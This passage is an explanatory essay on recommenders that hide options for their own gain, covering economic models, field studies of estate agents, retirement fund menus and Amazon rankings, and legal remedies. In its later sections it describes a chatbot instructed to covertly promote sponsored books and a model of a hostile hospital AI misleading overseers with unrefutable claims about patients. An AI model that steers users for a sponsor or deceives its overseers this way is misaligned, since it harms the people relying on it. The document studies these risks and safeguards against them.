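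Everyone who uses this recommender can still reach her favourite shop. The harm is wasted effort and the visits lost when people give up on the recommender. Diversion can also benefit shoppers, because a shop has more reason to keep its prices low when it receives more visitors who don't especially like it. A later paper, Hagiu and Jullien's *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (2013), finds that platforms have weaker incentives to divert consumers when they charge them for access. Other things being equal, a subscription service should therefore divert its users less than a free one.

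### How the need for trust limits paid recommendations

Lee (2021), in *Optimal Recommender System Design*, considers a recommender that charges sellers for recommendations. In the opening example, a shopper searches Amazon for bug spray, and Amazon has one sponsored place to fill. If Amazon simply auctions the place, the seller who will pay most wins, and the shopper learns nothing about whether the product suits her. She ignores it, and sellers stop bidding. Amazon can solve this by giving a discount to sellers whose products are a good match for her.

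A simplified version with one seller shows how large the discount has to be. Suppose the product has a 30% chance of suiting the chooser. It is worth 1 to her if it suits her, and otherwise she loses 1 by buying it. She can't tell beforehand whether it suits her, so without a recommendation she buys nothing. The seller's profit on a sale is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. The recommender knows whether the product suits her and names a commission. If the seller refuses to pay, the recommender shows the chooser nothing.

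| | Commission if it suits her | Commission if it doesn't | Recommender's revenue | Chooser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys whatever is shown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| She buys only if the average recommendation is worth it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Only suitable products shown, for a commission | 0.5 | Not shown | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Only suitable products shown, free of charge | 0 | Not shown | 0 | 0.30 |

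The first row shows a naive chooser. The recommender charges the commission that earns it most, whether or not the product suits her, so she loses on average. A sceptical chooser would refuse to buy on those terms. To keep her as a customer, the recommender has to charge less to promote suitable products and more to promote unsuitable ones, until half of the products it shows are suitable. She avoids the loss but is no better off than if she had bought nothing. The recommender also withholds the suitable product whenever the seller's profit is below 0.3, which happens 30% of the time.

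The need for trust protects the chooser from doing worse than her outside option, but it still leaves her well short of what she would get if the recommender showed every suitable product. She ended up in a similar position in the earlier examples, where the recommender knew exactly what she wanted. In those examples, though, she could judge the option herself, while here she can rely only on the recommender's record.

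The need for trust may not constrain the recommender at all. Lee explains that a shopper with no outside option follows any recommendation that contains some information about fit. Better information about sellers can help or harm consumers. Amazon, for example, sometimes asks sellers for receipts, which may reveal what they paid for their stock. This information helps consumers if it reduces what the recommender gains by favouring sellers who will pay more, and harms them if it increases that gain.

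### Why a platform might hide the middle

When a platform for hiring freelancers or tradespeople chooses what to show a customer, it can also change the prices she pays. *Scarcity by Design*, by Sarıtaç, Kaynar and Şahin, models a platform that takes a percentage of every sale and shows each customer one supplier at a time. She sees the price and how well the supplier suits her, then hires the supplier or waits for another. Some customers who wait leave the platform. Suppliers set their own prices, and both customers and suppliers decide whether to join.

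A platform may earn more by showing customers a mixture of the best and worst suppliers, and leaving out those in the middle, than by showing everyone the most suitable ones. A customer who has seen some poor suppliers expects to see more of them, so she becomes less selective. The best suppliers also face less competition from each other. Both effects let suppliers raise their prices, and the platform's commission rises with them.

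Suppose a good supplier is worth 100 to a customer, the going price is 60, and a customer who waits has a 90% chance of staying on the platform. If the platform shows only good suppliers, waiting is worth 36 to her, so she will pay up to 64 now. If half the suppliers it shows are not worth hiring, waiting is worth about 33, and she will pay up to 67. Once suppliers charge more, waiting is worth even less, and prices can rise again.

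The strategy works only if customers are patient and there are plenty of suppliers. Patience matters because customers may leave after seeing a poor supplier. In this illustration, about 9% leave before they see a good one. If half of customers left after each poor supplier, a third would leave before seeing a good one. Sarıtaç and colleagues find that when the strategy raises the platform's revenue, it generally benefits suppliers and hurts customers.

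The paper also considers a platform that can tell different groups of customers apart. This ability always raises the platform's revenue, partly through better matches and partly through higher prices, so customers as a whole may gain or lose. In the paper's numerical examples, it can hurt people who value the service less and patient people who hunt for bargains. These results come from a model, and the paper doesn't show that any real platform follows the strategy.

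### Estate agents and low-commission homes

An estate agent's stake is easier to measure than most, because the seller's listing states the commission. In *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017) studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Each seller offered a percentage of the price to whichever agency brought the buyer. Agents could see this percentage, but buyers couldn't. About 59% of sellers offered 2.5% and 31% offered 2%.

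On a $500,000 home, a commission of 2.5% brings the buyer's agency $12,500. An agent who keeps a typical 60% of that gets $7,500. She would get only $6,000 if the commission were 2%, so she has a reason to sell her client a home that pays 2.5% instead. If agents cared only about their clients, the commission wouldn't affect which homes sold, because buyers don't know what it is.

Overall, 65% of homes sold, but homes whose sellers offered less than 2.5% were 5 percentage points less likely to sell. Those that did sell took about 12% longer, and their sale prices hardly differed.

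Low-commission homes might simply be worse. But the gap, which was 9 points before any adjustment for the homes themselves, was still 7 after Barwick and colleagues controlled for 148 characteristics, including signs of renovation. When they also compared listings of the same property at different times, at high and low commissions, it was 9 again. They considered two other explanations:

- The seller's own agent may work less hard on these homes. The researchers compared pairs of homes that one agent had listed in the same year for nearly the same fee, and low commissions for the buyer's agent still went with fewer sales.
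- The sellers may be more patient and hold out for a higher price. Controls for how ambitious the asking price was reduced the gap from 9 points to 6, and controls for the quality of the seller's agency brought it to 5. A gap also remained in comparisons of different homes with the same seller.

The details of the pattern also fit steering. Compared with homes offering commissions above 2.5%, those offering exactly 2.5% were 3 points less likely to sell, and those offering less were 8 points less likely. A low commission hurt a listing more when many nearby homes offered a high one, since agents then had better-paying homes to show.

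This is strong evidence that commissions influence which homes agents sell. An agent could leave a home off the list of viewings, show it without enthusiasm, or put less effort into negotiating for it, and we can't tell these apart because the data record sales, not viewings. Some of the effect is probably withholding, but we can't say how much.

The study also measures costs to sellers, not buyers. It estimates that six months on the market would cost the owner of a $479,000 home about $12,700. A buyer whose agent steered her away from one home may have bought another that suited her just as well. She may still lose indirectly if steering keeps commissions high and sellers pass them on in their prices. New agencies that charged low commissions were less likely to grow than those that charged high ones, so cutting commissions was a poor way to win business.

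### Fund menus in retirement plans

Many American employees save for retirement through a 401(k) plan, where they choose funds from a menu that the employer and an outside company draw up. If that company is a fund manager, it can put its own funds on the menu. These plans match the models almost exactly, since a saver can't put plan money into a fund that isn't on her menu. For *It Pays to Set the Menu* (2015), Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu collected these menus from annual filings for 1998 to 2009.

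The researchers could compare the same fund on a menu run by its own manager and on one run by a rival. If a fund had performed badly enough to deserve removal, both managers should drop it at about the same rate.

Companies dropped 25.5% of other managers' funds each year but only 13.7% of their own, among funds in the worst tenth by performance over the previous three years. They were also more likely to add their own funds, and paid less attention to past performance when they did.

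The struggling funds that companies kept went on to trail comparable investments by about 3.96% a year, after adjustment for risk and style. This is evidence against the explanation that companies kept these funds because they knew the funds would recover. Savers generally did little to protect themselves by moving their money out of funds that performed poorly.

The clearest bias here is a failure to remove bad options, which is different from withholding good ones. Companies dropped about 15% of the best tenth of funds each year, whether or not the funds were their own, so there is little sign that they pushed out successful rivals. Withholding is more likely when companies add funds, because a place given to one of their own might otherwise have gone to a better fund from another manager. The 3.96% figure doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the fund with a benchmark, not with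 one left off the menu.

Adding a bad fund to the menu harms only the savers who don't ignore it, and they would be better off with a shorter menu. A company that wanted to protect them would remove the same funds that these companies tended to keep.

Legal duties and payments from rival fund managers both limit the bias. US law requires those who run a plan to act solely in savers' interests, and savers have sued over excessive fees. Rival managers can pay for a place in the plan, which gives a company a reason to include their funds, but not necessarily the best ones. Pool and colleagues cite a government report that found payments of 0.05% to 1.25% of the money invested. Employers may tolerate the bias because it can lower what they pay to have the plan run.

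### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to those of other sellers. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) asked 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. They compared Amazon's brands with other products in the same search, using 228,281 results from 3,019 searches.

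Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher on average. They also tended to be cheaper and have more reviews, which would raise any product's ranking. Controlling for price, ratings, delivery speed and relevance to the search reduced the advantage to three or four places. Sponsored products, whose sellers had paid for prominence, gained six to eight places in most versions of the analysis.

A few places in the results can matter, because in 72% of searches the shopper never looked beyond the first page. But Amazon might also have ranked its brands higher because more people click on and buy them, which the researchers couldn't observe. They studied the order of the results, not which products Amazon left out, and they say their findings don't necessarily mean consumers are worse off.

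Estimates of the advantage vary widely. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* puts it at 24 places on average, based on over 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's sites. That analysis controls only for "rudimentary" product characteristics, so differences in quality could account for more of the gap. Other researchers measured how visible products were across a whole site instead of in particular searches, and found almost no favouritism.

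Comparing ranks may be the wrong way to measure bias, since a brand can deserve a high rank for reasons that don't appear in the data. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) instead call a ranking biased if another ranking could produce a higher weighted total of what consumers and sellers gain. By this definition, a ranking that puts the platform's own product first isn't biased if moving the product down would help nobody.

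The same team later tested what happens when shoppers can't see Amazon's brands. For *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), new volunteers installed an extension that could also remove products from the page. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to see Amazon as usual, without Amazon's brands, or with a random set of products missing. The volunteers chose products in categories such as batteries and paper towels, and the chance of winning a prize gave them a reason to choose seriously. The researchers then followed their shopping for eight weeks.

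People who couldn't see Amazon's brands picked products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times but fewer reviews. They didn't search longer or shop more on other sites, and they were about as happy with what they received as people who had seen everything.

The researchers then used these choices to estimate how much shoppers value each feature of a product. In their model, removing Amazon's brands lowers *consumer surplus*, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.5%. About a tenth of that loss comes from other sellers raising prices, and most of the rest from the narrower choice. The loss exceeds 10% in some categories. Moving Amazon's brands down the page to where their features would place them also leaves shoppers slightly worse off, because some people particularly like these brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

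The experiment shows that shoppers can lose from a missing option without noticing, even when they find a close substitute. But the researchers did the hiding, and they hid the recommender's own products. Hiding a rival's brand might also hurt that brand's loyal customers, but the experiment didn't test this. The 5.5% also depends on the model, including an assumption about how strongly shoppers respond to prices, and it leaves out long-run effects such as new products. The volunteers were all frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer. One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after finishing the work.

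### What the field studies could observe

To measure withholding directly, a researcher needs to know which options existed, which ones the chooser saw, and what she picked. Each of these studies lacks some of this information.

| | All the options | What choosers saw | What they picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barwick and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pool and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Totals for each plan only |
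| Farronato and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Withholding is harder to study than ranking, so there is less evidence about it. Agents keep no public record of the homes they decide not to mention, and a website's visitors can't see the products that its search leaves out. The shortage of evidence therefore doesn't show that withholding is rare.

A more important gap for the theory is that none of these studies varies how much the recommender knows about the chooser, although the harm in the models depends heavily on it. An estate agent may know her client's budget and deadline, but the listings include neither. A retirement plan offers every employee the same menu, so the company that draws it up cannot tailor it to each saver. Amazon can personalize its search results, but the researchers didn't compare shoppers it knew well with shoppers it knew little about.

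The studies therefore support one part of the theory, that a recommender's stake affects what people end up with. They don't test whether a recommender that learns more about people uses that knowledge to show them fewer options.

### AI assistants with commercial incentives

A company can instruct an AI assistant to be biased, but bias can also arise without instruction. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, described at the start, tested instructed bias. Participants chose sponsored books far more often when the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote them.

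The result shows what a chatbot can do for a sponsor, but not how often companies tell chatbots to favour sponsors or whether chatbots would do so without being told. It also casts doubt on the idea that recommenders will limit paid recommendations to keep people's trust. They risk losing that trust only if people realize how they select, and most people who used the persuasive chatbot did not report noticing any bias.

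The test of shopping agents on Shopify's catalogue is closer to the second kind. The three Claude models had no sponsor, yet each tended to pick a particular coffee. A shopper who sees only a model's pick misses the other 19 products in the search results, much as if a paid recommender had hidden them. But the test had no shopper with known tastes, so we can't tell whether the models left out a better option.

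Assistants are easier to study than estate agents in one respect, because a researcher can give a model a fixed catalogue and record everything it leaves out. The researcher can also control what the model is told about the shopper and whether the company running it earns a commission.

In the earlier example of the four flats, the agent showed the client a worse flat when it knew that she had no other offer. An assistant that behaves like that agent would show worse products to a shopper who says she has nowhere else to buy, but only when it earns more from those products. If it shows her worse products with no commission at stake, the cause is more likely a mistake about what she wants.

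## What can choosers and regulators do about harmful withholding?

In the earlier example, the estate agent shows its client only flat C, worth 3 to her, although flat A is worth 10. If she could commit to taking A or nothing, the agent would show her A, because it earns 2 from A and nothing from a refusal. But if somebody else had already rented A, she would end up with nothing, even though she would gladly have taken B. Other remedies change what the recommender knows, what it earns or where else the chooser can go, but they also have drawbacks.

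### Refusing acceptable options in advance

A chooser usually doesn't know which options are available, so she can't demand a particular one. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a chooser who instead announces what kinds of option she will accept. The recommender then proposes an option. The chooser can check that it meets her rule, but she can't see what else the recommender had.

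This example adapts one from the 2008 version of the paper. An agent has two flats, and each is equally likely to be good or poor. A good flat is worth 10 to the client and 5 to the agent. A poor one is worth 1 to the client and 9 to the agent.

| Client's rule | Client's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any flat | 3.25 | 8.00 |
| Accept only a good flat | 7.50 | 3.75 |
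| Accept a good flat always and a poor one half the time | 7.63 | 4.88 |

If she accepts any flat, she gets a good one only when both of the agent's flats are good, which happens a quarter of the time. If she refuses poor flats, she gets a good one whenever the agent has one, which happens three-quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter she gets nothing, though a poor flat would have been worth 1 to her.

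The third rule is slightly better for her and much better for the agent. An agent with a good flat earns 5 by showing it and an average of 4.5 by showing a poor one, so it still shows the good one. The rule works only if the agent can't come back with another flat after a refusal. Armstrong and Vickers also doubt that anyone could commit to a random rule in practice.

Strictness helps the chooser only because the agent has more than one flat to offer. With a single flat, she would average 5.5 by accepting anything and 5 by refusing poor flats. With three flats, she would average about 2.1 by accepting anything and about 8.8 by refusing poor flats.

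Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the recommender sometimes has more than one option, the chooser's best rule refuses some options that would benefit her. She loses very little by refusing an option that is barely better than nothing, and the recommender may then propose a much better one. When she cares only about her own payoff, she should also require a higher payoff from options that the recommender likes more.

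One version gives an exact formula. Options are worth between −1 and 1 to the chooser and between 0 and 1 to the recommender, with all combinations equally likely. The number of options is random (it follows a Poisson distribution) and averages µ. She should accept an option worth u to the recommender only if it is worth at least this much to her:

µu/(4 + µu)

If there are four options on average, an option worth 1 to the recommender must be worth at least 0.5 to her, and this minimum rises to 0.9 if there are 36. The table shows what she gets on average from this rule and from two simpler ones.

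| Average number of options | Accept anything beneficial | Best single cut-off | Cut-off from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A chooser who accepts anything beneficial gains little from a larger selection, as in the earlier case where the two sides' rankings were unrelated, but if she commits to a cut-off, she gets most of the benefit for herself. A single cut-off does almost as well as the formula, and she can apply it without knowing what the recommender earns from each option. Armstrong and Vickers (2009) also analyse a chooser who can't observe those earnings.

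But she needs a rough idea of how many options there are. A cut-off of 0.8 suits 36 options. If she used it when there were only four on average, she would get 0.30, which is less than she would get by accepting anything beneficial.

Regulators face the same problem when firms propose mergers. Suppose one merger would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, and another would raise profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 4. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the first because it is more profitable, and the total gain is 6. If the regulator approves only mergers that benefit consumers, the firm proposes the second, and the total gain is 9. So a regulator that values profits and consumers equally can do better by judging mergers only by their effect on consumers. But it then blocks the first merger even when the firm has no other to propose.

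When a recommender has to search for options, strict rules also reduce its effort, because the chooser will refuse more of what it finds. Armstrong and Vickers show that, to keep it searching, she may even have to accept some options that harm her. They also cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which restrictions made people less motivated, an effect that Armstrong and Vickers's model leaves out.

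The hardest part is keeping to the rule. When the agent says it has only poor flats, the client would gain by relenting. But if the agent expects her to relent, it will claim to have only poor flats even when it has a good one. A company can write its cut-off into a purchasing policy that its buyers can't waive, but a person looking for a flat has no similar way to commit herself. She also needs the right to take nothing. Guo and Shmaya's *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) points out that if she had to pick something from whatever the agent proposed, it would propose only its own favourite.

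### Making it safe for the recommender to show more

If the client knew that the agent had exactly two flats, and she could inspect both, she could demand to see them, but she can't do that if she doesn't know how many it has. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study what she should do instead. In their model, the recommender can hide options but can't invent them, and the chooser can judge everything it shows her. She commits to a rule for what she will pick from each possible menu.

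Suppose the agent always has flat B, worth 7 to the client and 5 to the agent, and sometimes also has flat A, worth 10 to the client and 2 to the agent. If the client knew the agent had both, she could refuse everything unless the agent showed her both, and then take A. Gan and Li call this a "shoot-the-agent" rule, because the client responds to any omission by imposing the worst outcome she can on the agent.

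If she doesn't know whether the agent has A, that rule would also punish an agent that has only B. But if she picks her favourite from the menu, an agent with both flats will hide A, and she will always get 7. To see A, she has to make sure the agent earns at least as much by showing both flats as by showing only B. She can do this by committing to take A when she sees both, and to take B only 40% of the time when she sees it alone. The agent then earns 2 on average either way, so it has no reason to hide A.

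This rule raises her average payoff from 7 to 8.56 if the agent has A 80% of the time. If the agent has A only half the time, it lowers her average payoff from 7 to 6.4, because she refuses a flat worth 7 to her when the agent has nothing else to show. She does equally well with or without the rule when the agent has A about 58% of the time.

Gan and Li prove a general result for recommenders that can be ranked so that each has everything the one below it has and more. Over some ranges, the chooser does what she would do if she knew what the recommender had, which usually means taking her favourite option. Over the others, she keeps the recommender's payoff the same however much it shows, because a recommender that would earn less by showing more would hide the extra options.

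The same reasoning applies to evidence. Suppose 30% of products deserve a regulator's approval, and a company can choose how to test them. With a perfect test, the regulator would approve 30%. With a test that is right 70% of the time, 42% of products would pass, and half of those would be good, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them. So a company with the perfect test has a reason to hide it. In Gan and Li's solution, the regulator offers the same approval rate, somewhere between 30% and 42%, to every company whose evidence meets a minimum standard, so companies no longer gain by hiding a better test. If the rate is above 30%, the regulator approves some products that it could have known were bad.

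These rules are hard to follow. The chooser has to know how likely each set of options is, and sometimes has to randomly refuse an option she wants. An organization that deals with the same recommender many times might manage this by setting quotas, but a shopper is unlikely to.

### Limiting what the recommender knows and does

The remedies so far assume that the chooser can judge an option once she sees it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a hospital lets an AI decide whom to treat and can't check its reasoning. The AI has either the same goal as the hospital or the exact opposite goal, and the hospital doesn't know which. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1 to the hospital, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating anyone is worth 0.

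As safeguards, the hospital can fix the share of patients that the AI treats, and it can limit how much the AI's data reveals about who will benefit. In the paper's main example, treatment works for 4/9 of patients, and the hospital judges each design by a weighted average of its worst case (5/8) and best case (3/8).

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
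| Unrestricted data, 4/9 treated | 0.444 | −0.444 | −0.111 |
| Restricted data, 1/6 treated | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.028 |

With unrestricted data, a hostile AI can find patients for whom the treatment is certain to fail. Lowering the share of patients the AI treats doesn't improve the trade-off, because it reduces the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same amount. Restricting the data improves it by preventing the AI from identifying any group in which treatment works for fewer than a third of patients. A hostile AI can then do less damage per patient, while a helpful one can still find patients who are certain to benefit. However, the restriction also lowers the best case from 0.444 to 0.167.

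If treatment is unlikely to help, this restriction should limit how well the AI can identify patients who won't benefit, but not how well it can identify those who will. If treatment is likely to help, the reverse applies. Fudenberg and Liang also find that the hospital should rely on the AI first where the usual decision is the closest call. With success rates of 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 70% for those aged 40–75 and 10% for the oldest, a hospital that grows more cautious should withdraw the AI from the oldest group first and the youngest last.

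Limiting the AI to an advisory role does not make it safer in this model. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) let the AI report how patients' characteristics relate to success, and the hospital then treats everyone who seems likely to benefit. Suppose treatment works for 40% of patients, and one characteristic separates them from the 60% who won't benefit. A hostile AI can claim that treatment works for two-thirds of the 60% and for none of the 40%. The hospital can't refute this claim because it fits the known average of 40%, so the hospital treats the 60% who won't benefit. If the AI made the decisions but could treat only 40% of patients, it could harm at most 40%.

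An AI adviser does less damage if its data lets it single out only a small group. If treatment works for 25% of patients and the AI can distinguish only 1% of patients from the rest, it can't make treatment look worthwhile for the other 99%, because that would contradict the known average success rate.

A recommender that only filters differs from both kinds of AI. If the chooser can judge what it shows her, even a hostile filter can't leave her worse off than her outside option. It can only deprive her of gains, and limiting how many options it may remove limits that loss. Suppose 100 options have values spread at random between 0 and 1. Her favourite is worth 0.99 on average. A hostile filter that may remove ten options would remove her ten favourites and leave her with 0.89, while one that may remove 90 would leave her with 0.10. But the stricter limit also means that a helpful filter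 can spare her only ten options instead of 90. If she can't judge what she sees, she again faces the danger that Fudenberg and Liang describe, and requiring a broad menu may not help either, as in the cherry-picking model.

The case for restricting data also carries over, but for a different reason. Fudenberg and Liang's restrictions stop an AI from finding people to harm. In the line examples, restrictions stop a recommender from learning how little it needs to offer. There, too, the best restriction may be one-sided, because a client gains if her agent learns of another offer worth 5 to her but may lose if it learns that she has no other offer.

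Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is harsher than most choosers need to plan for, because a shop that wants its commission isn't trying to make its customers as unhappy as possible. They leave partly aligned AI to future work, along with the question of which data would satisfy a given limit. A company might also infer from a person's behaviour what she chose not to tell it.

### Testing what a recommender prefers

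A chooser could use these remedies more selectively if she knew the recommender's preferences. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) works out what an observer can learn by giving an AI different lists of options and recording what it recommends from each. But the AI may overlook some options or even recommend something that isn't on the list, so a strange recommendation may come from a misreading rather than a different preference.

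Suppose an assistant recommends flat B from a list of A and B, and flat C from a list of A, B and C. Kops and Tsakas assume that if an assistant considers an option on one list, it also considers that option on any longer list that includes everything on the first. The assistant must have considered B to recommend it from the first list, so it also considered B on the second and preferred C. But we can't infer anything about A from the two recommendations, because the assistant may have overlooked it both times. An assistant's recommendations can therefore all suit the user even though its preferences differ from hers.

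How much the observer can learn depends on what she can assume about these misreadings:

| Assumption about the AI | What its recommendations reveal |
|---|---|
| It considers on a longer list whatever it considers on a shorter one | Part of its ranking |
| It may mistake options for one another, but always in the same way and never two for the same one | Its full ranking |
| It recommends only options on the list, but may overlook any of the others | Nothing about its ranking |
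| It recommends only options on the list, and considers on a longer list whatever it considers on a shorter one | Its full ranking |

The third row is a problem for regulators because a company whose assistant never recommends a rival's product can say that the assistant overlooked it, and no set of recommendations can disprove this. The fourth row rules out this excuse. The assistant must consider any option that is alone on a list, so it must also consider that option on every longer list. Its recommendation therefore shows that it prefers the recommended option to every other option on the list. For 20 products, a tester could find the full ranking with 19 requests by removing the recommended product each time and asking again.

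Even a full ranking can mislead if the recommender considers what the chooser will accept. The estate agent earns 10 from flat D and 9 from flat C, but shows C because the client would refuse D. A tester who applied Kops and Tsakas's method would conclude that the agent prefers C to D. To separate what the agent wants from what it expects the client to accept, the tester would have to vary the client's outside option as well as the list.

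Real assistants also sometimes give different answers to the same request, as the test on Shopify's catalogue showed. Kops and Tsakas's model doesn't include this randomness, though they suggest adding it in future work. The method also requires the tester to control the list. A laboratory with a fixed catalogue can do this easily, but a shopper who sees only what the assistant returns cannot.

### Giving the chooser somewhere else to go

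A better outside option can help a chooser without any test or vow. In the example with four flats, a client with another offer worth 5 gets B instead of C. A second estate agent can have the same effect. Suppose two agents both know all four flats, each shows the client one of them, and an agent earns a commission only if she takes the flat through that agent. If both show the same flat, each has an even chance of the commission.

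The agents can't both keep showing C, because each would expect 4.5 and could earn 5 by switching to B. They may both settle on B, where each expects 2.5, because an agent that switched to A would win the client but earn only 2. They may also both settle on A, because an agent that switched to B would lose her. Competition therefore raises the client's payoff from 3 to at least 7, but doesn't guarantee 10.

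This works because each agent wants to be the one that makes the sale. In the model where options lie on a line, by contrast, a recommender cares only about the outcome, not who brings it about. If two recommenders both want 1 and know that the chooser's favourite is 0.3, both will offer 0.6, and neither has a reason to offer less. Two shopping assistants that earn the same commissions from the same sellers may likewise differ very little if they don't need to compete for the user.

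The chooser may also benefit from a fallback that she would hate to use. Gan and Li prove that if she can commit to a rule, she is never worse off for having more options that don't depend on the recommender, partly because they may give her a stronger threat. They give the example of a politician who depends on civil servants for workable reforms and has the unattractive alternative of fighting them. The threat of a fight can make the civil servants more forthcoming even if she never carries it out, as long as they believe she would.

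Data portability lets people take their records from one service to another, which makes it easier to switch. A new recommender that shares the chooser's goals can use her history to find what she likes right away. But if its goals differ from hers, it can use the same history to work out the least it has to offer her. Portability is safest when she can choose which records to move and rivals have to compete for her business.

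Direct search is the simplest alternative. As the line example showed, it can get the chooser a better offer even if she never uses it. She loses that protection if a company replaces its search page with an assistant that shows one product.

### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and how users can change those criteria. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalization or turn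 off recommendations altogether.

Disclosing the criteria helps a chooser only if it can change her decision. The estate agent's client may learn that the agent earns more from flat C, but she will still take C if her alternative is worth nothing to her. If she can't judge the flat, she needs to know how many others the agent could have shown her. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to disclose that number.

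The models give mixed results on whether feeds without profiling help choosers. On average, choosers in the original line example do best when the recommender knows nothing about them, but in the second example they do better when it learns whether their favourites are below 1/2.

She may also lose useful filtering. In the earlier example with 99 options, a recommender with her profile would get her the best option if it shared her ranking and the worst if it had the opposite one. Without her profile, its pick would be effectively random, which on average gives her a result halfway between the two. She should turn profiling off only if she thinks the recommender is more likely to have the opposite ranking than to share hers. The EU rule leaves this decision to her, which is better than a ban if she can tell which services to trust, but the test results above suggest that this is difficult.

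A user's choice of feed also has to last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easier way to select a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) covers a few very large companies, known as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids them to favour their own products and services over other companies' similar ones in ranking and in the related indexing and crawling. Indexing and crawling matter for withholding because a search engine can't show a page it hasn't indexed. In March 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Google was breaking this rule by favouring its own services, such as shopping and hotel booking, in search results.

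The rule targets only one kind of stake, so it would not stop an agent from favouring flat C, which belongs to somebody else but earns the agent the highest commission. Equal treatment also does not always help shoppers, as Farronato and colleagues' estimates for Amazon's brands showed. The Act's portability rule, Article 6(9), requires gatekeepers to give users free, continuous access to their data and to let them move it elsewhere. This may do more for choosers because it strengthens their alternatives.

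A rule about pay can remove the reason to withhold. If the estate agent earned the same from every flat, it would lose nothing by showing A, though it might work less hard or push whichever flat was quickest to let. The United States took a step in this direction for home sales through a legal settlement by the National Association of Realtors. In August 2024, the shared databases that agents use to find homes stopped displaying sellers' offers of commission to buyers' agents. Before touring a home, buyers must also sign an agreement that states what their agent will earn. Sellers can still offer a commission outside the databases, so an agent may still find out which homes pay more, but the agreement stops the agent from collecting more than the amount it states.
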